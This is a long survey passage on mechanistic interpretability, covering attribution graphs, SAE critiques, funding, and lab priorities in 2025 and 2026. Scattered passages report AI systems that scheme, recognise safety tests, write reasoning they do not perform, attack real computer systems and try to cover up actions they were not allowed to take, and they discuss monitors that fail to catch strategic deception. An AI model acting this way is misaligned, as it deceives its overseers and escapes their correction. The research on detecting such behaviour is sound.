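A dictionary for one layer shows which features are active there, but not how the model computed them or how it uses them. Templeton's team had begun to study how features affect the model's output. They gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and removed each active feature in turn. The two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

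To trace a path through several layers, researchers have to get past the MLPs, whose nonlinear neurons mix many features together. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda proposed transcoders for this in 2024. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder takes in an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, again using a few entries from a large dictionary:

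L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The transcoder can then replace the MLP. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the weight of the direct connection between an early feature i and a later feature j is the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ of feature i's decoder vector and feature j's encoder vector. If feature i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the input of feature j. Researchers can again interpret the weights between units, as Olah's team had done with curve detectors.

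Models often build the same feature over several layers, so training a separate transcoder for each layer produces many near-copies of it. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace those copies.

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw what they called attribution graphs. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The procedure has four steps:

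1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. In the 18-layer model, this version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.
2. For one particular prompt, fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their original values, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how much each token, feature and error term contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
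4. Delete the weak contributions, then group and label the features that remain.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in the second step, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. That evidence has to come from intervening on the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

One graph covered the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

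The graph contained both routes. The token "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the words "capital" and "state" activated features that promote the name of any capital. Together, these two groups activated features that promote "Austin". A weaker connection also led from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The researchers then changed the features in the original model. As the graph implied, suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and the ones for "Austin", but left the Texas features about the same. In a more demanding test, they recorded the California features that were active when the prompt named Oakland, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". The model had therefore represented the state as a separate step,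 and later layers used whichever state was represented there.

A second graph traced how the model rhymed. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although the model produces one token at a time, it had chosen the rhyme first and then wrote a line to reach it.

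Ameisen explained these results to a wider audience on an O'Reilly podcast, and also described why the model sometimes invents facts about people. When someone asks about a person, features that promote "I don't know" are active by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress these defaults. When the team forced the suppressing features on for an invented name, Michael Batkin, the model answered anyway, and some real errors seemed to have the same cause. In other cases the model wrote out a calculation that it was not performing internally. Ameisen summed this up as "it could be lying to you", although the mismatch does not show an intention to mislead.

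He also said that models plan ahead "a lot of the time". The rhymes show that a model can plan ahead, but not how common this is in ordinary prose.

Willison, an observer outside Anthropic, was impressed by the finding that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, he said he thought this hinted at "an intriguing level of generalization".

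### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and even their graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

The method's largest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can show that a head carried information from one word to another but not why the head attended to the first word. For an induction head, this leaves out most of the explanation. In the sentence about Mrs Ortega, a graph could show the name being copied to the end, but not the match between the two occurrences of "Mrs" that made the head attend to the name.

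The error terms have no interpretation, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although the model may give an answer because a feature was suppressed. Researchers can find such features, including the "I don't know" features, only by comparing prompts. Because the team trained the transcoder to match the MLPs' outputs, it may compute the same outputs in a different way. Interventions can reveal this mismatch, but only on the paths that researchers test.

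Each graph describes one prompt. To claim that a model generally finds capitals in two steps, a researcher has to repeat the analysis on many prompts, and labeling the features takes human work each time.

In Anthropic's fellowship program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built a library for drawing attribution graphs, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which works with openly available models and connects to Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features. Users can draw a graph for their own prompt, then set any feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second version of Gemma Scope, which added transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

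## Research communities, training programs and money, 2021 to 2026

Researchers who drew attribution graphs for Claude and those who had trained probes on BERT wanted to know much the same thing, but for years the two groups barely read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split to a historical accident. When Chris Olah's team moved from image networks to language in 2021, it did not engage with the NLP researchers already pursuing similar aims.

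Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side (Wiegreffe co-wrote the 2019 reply defending attention), so their account is one party's, although they give the newcomers a good deal of credit.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

They found that people used "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses. The table applies each sense to the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning used to recover parse trees from BERT.

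| Sense | What it covers | Does the structural probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal steps inside a network between input and output | No, because its evidence is correlational |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the community that grew out of AI safety | No, because its authors worked in NLP |
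| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, in which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the safety community's early work. It would exclude even the account of induction heads, because that account doesn't explain how the model recognizes a repeating pattern.

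The narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic interpretability" describes who did the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by whether the lead authors had entered the field through AI safety or the NLP conferences. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network.

### Forums and the charge of rediscovery

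Until mid-2023 the safety group shared most of its research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Its members often came to the field from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival. Some people in the wider safety community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the group may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know the work existed.

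When the group began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that its members were unfamiliar with anything written before Anthropic's 2021 paper. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed the probing literature, wrote that one paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

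The charge is fair for several methods. Neel Nanda credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues in his 2022 guide to the field, although Vig's and Geiger's teams had applied it to neural networks two years earlier. NLP researchers had also been using sparse codes since at least 2018. The charge is weaker for induction heads. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, but Olah's team explained how heads in different layers work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited their NLP colleagues. They also found that the safety group more often backed up its readings of attention patterns with causal experiments.

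In his guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture, research taste and standards for judging evidence, without trying to define it strictly in technical terms. The resulting boundary was hard to apply, since he counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the editing method that Meng's team had developed alongside it.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report a firmer defense, that detailed accounts of mechanisms give deeper insight into a model's behavior. This is a good reason to do such work, but it does not separate the two groups, since in 2020 Geiger's team presented its first comparison of a network with an explicit algorithm at BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's workshop.

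### Steps toward each other

Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, publicly invited the safety group to submit its work to NLP venues. In 2023 the workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where researchers discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community's new interest in peer review had not extended to the specialist NLP venues. The ACL, the main NLP association, had helped discourage submissions with a rule that restricted authors from circulating papers publicly around the time of review. It has since dropped the rule.

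ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in July 2024. Its organizers included Nanda and Lawrence Chan from the safety group, as well as Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who had published in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe welcomed such mixed programs but cited the workshop as an example of the safety group's habit of founding new venues instead of joining existing ones.

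By then many NLP researchers were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explained this partly by incentives. They wrote that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and student societies at elite universities held discussions of the subject with free pizza.

Publication counts give a poor idea of how fast the field grew. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found 23 publications from 2024 and isolated works from 2010 to 2022. A search for "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 publications for 2024. The count of 23 is an undercount, because the database does not list forum posts and many relevant papers never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". It therefore cannot show whether Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that the safety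 group accounts for much of the recent growth in interpretability research.

### How newcomers learned the methods

Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic, because he was frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. The free programming library loads open models such as GPT-2 and lets the user save or replace an activation with a few lines of code, which is most of what ablation and patching require. Around the end of that year he published a glossary, a guide to getting started, and "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a list with difficulty ratings. A beginner with one graphics card could choose a problem, such as finding the circuit for a simple task in a small model, and start work.

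The ARENA program in London teaches the same skills in a course and publishes its materials online. In the exercises, students build a transformer, find induction heads and reproduce the indirect-object circuit. Beginners can also use Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin launched in 2023, without writing code.

This training also passed on the community's neglect of earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe noticed that popular tutorials often covered language-model research only from 2021 or 2022 onward, so a newcomer could learn to train probes without hearing about control tasks.

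People who wanted to do research full time usually entered the field through MATS, a program that has paired newcomers with experienced safety researchers since 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. According to MATS's undated profile *Neel Nanda*, he has mentored about 50 of its alumni. That figure covers only one mentor's trainees, some of whom may have left the field.

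### Grants to universities

Much of the early outside money came from charities that worried about catastrophic risks from AI and found arguments like Olah's persuasive. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It supported David Bau, whose laboratory at Northeastern University had helped to develop causal tracing and ROME. In November 2022, after an earlier grant that April, it recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on language models. It later added $116,072 for Sam Marks to work in the laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023), and then a further $1,095,017 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

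Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard to study how far language models represent their users and themselves. It classed all these grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so safety money was funding established academics outside the safety group as well as researchers within it.

More money was available for safety research as a whole. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy announced plans to give roughly $40 million over five months. But the call covered 21 research areas, including defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and theoretical work on alignment, so only part of the money can have gone to interpretability.

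Other funders became more specific about what they wanted. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior in AI models, according to the listing *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

### Teams inside the AI companies

Anthropic has had an interpretability team, led by Olah, since its founding. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the team, said on O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that its mandate is "basically" to understand how the models work. Tom McGrath started Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda now leads.

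OpenAI's work was less continuous. After Olah's group left, a new group, the Superalignment team, produced the large dictionary for GPT-4. OpenAI had already disbanded that team when it published the results in June 2024, as the South Korean newspaper 매일경제 reported in *오픈AI, 챗GPT ‘환각’ 이유 밝힌다…역설계로 오작동 원인 추적*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team, were among the paper's authors.

These teams could study their employers' unreleased models and use the companies' computing power, advantages that million-dollar grants could not buy. Bau's laboratory and most MATS trainees depended on models that companies chose to release.

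### Goodfire

McGrath left DeepMind and in 2024 helped to found Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools. His co-founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting start-up. It raised money three times in 18 months:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
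| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

The first row comes from Goodfire and the second from Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) lists its investors, but the headline gets the amount wrong. It was $150 million, according to the title of Goodfire's announcement.

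Anthropic's investment in the 2025 round attracted attention because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited by the Chinese site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

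Goodfire told investors that, besides improving safety, its methods could help developers debug and redesign models and could extract scientific knowledge from them. Its main example was a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, which it reported finding by studying another company's model of chemical changes to DNA. In an announcement about its fundraising, Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

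In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's account of the report, unnamed sources said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

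The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire.

On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that would work with its internal models. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behavior, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, though the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help for OpenAI but thought it looked like contract work.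 Goodfire can be useful to OpenAI in that role, but a supplier that hopes to sell to every large developer has a reason to avoid embarrassing any of them.

### A new field, or a crowded one?

In 2021 Olah's team knew of no other project like its own work on transformers. About four years later the field had free tools, courses, conference workshops, academic grants and teams at the leading AI companies. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain about forgotten literature, but they credit the safety group with interpretability's new popularity. Few research communities grow that quickly, although a valuation of $1.25 billion reflects investors' expectations rather than what researchers have learned about models.

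Critics within AI safety worried that the growth took resources away from other work, and even Richard Ngo, a defender of the field, thought it had attracted too many junior researchers. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Part of the attraction may have been that a student could finish a project on a small model with free software, regardless of the project's value for safety.

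Researchers also crowded into the same topics within the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that work from Anthropic often set the agenda, citing eleven follow-ups to its sparse autoencoder results from 2024 alone. With so many people working on one method, a basic flaw in it would affect much of the field's output.

It is harder to say how much other safety research lost to interpretability. Many newcomers had no background in machine learning, and some might never have worked on AI safety without an accessible way in. The 2025 call covered 21 areas, so funders had not put everything into one approach either. But experienced mentors have limited time, and a mentor who trains 50 people in interpretability has less time to train people in other areas.

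Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 of a different danger, that many people might leave mechanistic interpretability and some of the money could disappear if safety researchers lost faith in it. They expected others to continue out of scientific curiosity, as long as there were opaque models to understand.

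## Negative results, lower aims and a new claim for neurons, 2024 to 2026

Many of the new researchers worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Developers had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations using few active features, which doesn't show whether an SAE is useful. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes on a practical task. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

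### Tests against simpler methods

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from Gemma 2's activations. Smith and his colleagues had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern that separates harmful from harmless training examples, including accidental ones, whereas a probe limited to a few interpretable features should have to rely on the concept of harmful intent.

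The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those it had trained on. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 SAE features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data, which better resembles the task, closed only about half the gap.

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a broader test in "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" (2025), on 113 datasets with yes/no labels. They chose difficult conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts might help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes did best on some datasets. The team also tested whether having SAE probes available would help a researcher. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on a validation set, first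 from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes included. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

AxBench (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested steering in two sizes of Gemma 2. The model had to answer an ordinary request while the researchers steered it toward a concept. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (a), followed the request (b) and read fluently (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

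score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The team set the whole score to 0 if any grade was 0, so a model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asked would fail. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Steering with SAE features scored only 0.165, and steering with a direction calculated as the difference between two average activations scored 0.239.

SAEs also did badly at detecting concepts, with an average AUC of 0.695 against 0.942 for the difference between averages. The team had picked each SAE feature by its automatically written label. When they used labeled examples to pick the features instead, the average AUC rose to 0.917, so many of the failures came from choosing the wrong feature. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) found the same problem in steering. A feature can fire on texts about a concept without making the model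 write about it. After they discarded features with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples.

These repairs make SAEs look better, but they require extra data or testing to find the right feature. Someone who already has labeled examples can use them to train a probe instead.

### Features with holes

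The sparsity penalty can make a feature a poor detector by suppressing it in cases where it should fire. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption. They looked for features that indicate a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. A feature might fire on almost every word beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1. The activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE can rebuild it from two entries, each with the value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also learn a single entry that points diagonally between them. The sum has length √2, so this entry needs a value of about 1.41, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors a "short" feature that also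 carries the information about S, and an S feature that does not fire on "short".

A researcher who read the texts that activate the S feature would see only words beginning with S and might consider it a reliable detector. A deception feature could seem just as reliable while missing a kind of lie that a narrower feature had absorbed. Chanin's team found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing their size or sparsity did not solve it. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced it by training nested dictionaries, in which a small set of general features has to rebuild the activation without help from the narrower ones, though these dictionaries rebuilt activations slightly less accurately.

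The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. When each dictionary had 131,000 entries, two SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. The older SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

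A list of separate features can also leave out how concepts relate to one another. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives the example of networks that arrange the days of the week in a plane, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. An SAE might find a feature for each day without revealing the rotation.

By 2025 the disappointment had spread outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

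### Random networks and random dictionaries

When researchers trained SAEs on randomly initialized transformers, the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish them from trained models. Some features from trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but an average over thousands of features can hide them. The scores may be similar because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If a feature in a random network fires only on the word "river", a person or a language model can describe it easily, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

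Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran further sanity checks on SAEs. They first made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real language models, the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept part of the dictionary, such as the directions of its entries, fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when the team used a few features as a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 when it edited features to change the model's output.

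Because these baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, the scores researchers had been reporting are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features. The result does not prove that the features of ordinary SAEs are meaningless, because the baselines were only partly random. Training could still adjust the rest of the SAE, and with tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, it may also have found some close to useful ones.

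### Finding what nobody has labeled

In most of the practical tests, researchers used an SAE to find or control a concept they had already named. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" (2025) that this was the wrong use for SAEs. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers can instead run an SAE over all the headlines and see which features are more common in the popular ones.

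DeepMind's team came to a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they call SAEs a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery" and credit them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The rhyming circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example, since researchers could notice the "rabbit" features without a dataset of planned rhymes. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset instead.

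The defense is reasonable, but SAEs also need to be compared with other methods when they are used for discovery. Smith and his colleagues found SAEs fairly helpful for finding accidental patterns in their datasets. Kantamneni's team also used SAEs to find accidental patterns and poor labels, then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs.

Research on SAEs continued. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included early work on "turn-averaged" SAEs from its fellowship program.

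### DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and would work instead on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Pragmatic Vision*, each project starts from a goal, such as preventing models from acting differently during tests. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would indicate progress toward the goal. They try prompting, steering and probes first, and develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

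Part of the reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now seemed to scheme or recognize tests, and researchers could train such behavior into a model to check whether their tools found it. But the team was also disappointed with the ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still left a large error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers removed a component, other parts of the model compensated, as GPT-2's backup heads had done, and this made interventions hard to interpret. Most techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use other software.

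Nanda and his colleagues thought they could have learned this sooner. They had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. Their favorite counterexample was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often recognized safety tests. No method, including SAE features, suppressed this recognition better than a steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

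A proxy task can mislead researchers too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team also wants results within about ten years, and especially values results in the next two to five because AGI might arrive by then. Someone who expects AGI much later has less reason to hurry, but the team maintains that frequent tests against reality would still speed up the research.

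Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of completely reverse-engineering models. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focused on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is computing at different levels of detail.

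Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Jack Lindsey feared this would work less well as models did more of their thinking internally. Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read activations could make up for this if they are ready in time.

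Lindsey also pointed out that Claude and other AI systems had already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and which parts of its situation led it to do them. Anthropic also wanted to anticipate how training would affect a model's alignment. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalize.

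### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the older goal in "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability" (December 2025). He compared partial methods to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each statement reveals a little, and together they can give a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so the programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought a full view would matter most when two explanations predict the same behavior, such as when a model could be either scheming or simply helpful.

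His other argument was about future models, which may be very different from today's. If researchers know only that a steering direction worked on the last model, they have little reason to trust it on the next, but knowing why it worked makes them more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies. The counterargument from Nanda's team was that a theory without practical tests can be wrong for years before anyone finds out.

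Gao and colleagues had published some evidence for the ambitious approach in November 2025, in "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits". They made a model's weights sparse during training, whereas an SAE makes activations sparse after training. After every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which limited how widely a circuit could spread through the network.

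The models learned to continue Python code. One small task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit, the team mean-ablated as many components as possible while keeping performance at a set level. The surviving circuit worked as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active for either kind of quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
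2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark.

This circuit explains why the attention head attends to the tokens it does, which Anthropic's attribution graphs leave out. Across the team's test tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss.

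But the models were tiny, and the team could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, so nobody would build a leading model this way. Gao's team had early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and linking the two at each layer, so that changes to the sparse model carry over to the ordinary one. That would help only if the sparse model computes things in the same way as the ordinary one.

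### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that ordinary networks might not need untangling. He also rejected evidence for superposition that he had helped to find.

His best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, he recalls that when he finally spent a few seconds looking for a common feature, he saw a V shape. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Doberman's face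 or a snail's shell. These cases are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the resemblance between cats and cars, because the description "cat and car detector" would not predict them.

The other example was the circuit that spreads a car detector's signal over several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

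Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with the kind of architectural improvements later designers used to help deep layers learn, and judged them broadly readable at every size. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix them more. In a smaller network, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for each kind. In a version with the original size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

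This is his strongest argument about vision. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* had treated the network's polysemantic neurons as a product of superposition, and used SAEs to get around them. An SAE that splits a neuron into cats and cars does not settle whether the neuron represents one feature or several, because SAEs also split genuine features into narrower ones.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

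In other cases the observer lacked the right tool. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the software used to describe it processed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

For modern language models, Cammarata gave a preliminary estimate based on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of its "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

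A pole is half of a neuron's range. In models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, and g and u are two sets of weights. The first reading acts as a gate, while the second can be positive or negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so its positive and negative activations, called its two poles, can push the model's predictions toward w or away from it.

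Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata had also started. The two figures measure different things. The table shows what each one measures and includes a recent reanalysis of the older model.

| Result | Model | What was counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An explanation by GPT-4 had to predict more than half the variance in activation |
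| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The 2023 standard was much stricter in one respect, because an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron fires. "References to the *Titanic*" may describe what a neuron mainly responds to and still predict its activations badly, especially the weak ones that other ships cause. The 2023 results also depended on how well GPT-4 could write and apply explanations. Counting positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure, since a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes.

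The 70% figure, from Hindustan Times, helps separate these causes because it concerns the same model as the 1.7% figure. Better tools and a different standard must therefore account for the entire increase from 1.7% to 70%. Only the smaller increase from 70% to 90% could reflect a more readable model, and the change from neurons to poles may explain some of it.

Cammarata acknowledged that the percentage depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and what one counts as a single thing. He had considered leaving the figure out, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

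### Critics and replies

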